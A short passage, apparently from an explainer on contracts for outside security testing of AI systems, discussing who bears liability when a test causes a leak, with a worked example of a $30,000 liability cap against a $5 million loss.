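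Liability is the hardest term to settle from these cases, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its account who will pay for the damage. The Record expected the Hugging Face attack to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards. Those who sign an agreement can divide the cost among themselves, but an outsider can still make a claim against any of them.

A limit on the tester's liability can also leave the firm with nearly all the loss. If the contract limits the tester's liability to its $30,000 fee, a leak that costs $5 million leaves $4.97 million for the firm, the vendor and their insurers to divide. The tester could accept a higher limit, but it would need insurance and charge more. Keeping real secrets out of the test copy is cheaper and means that a leak does little damage.
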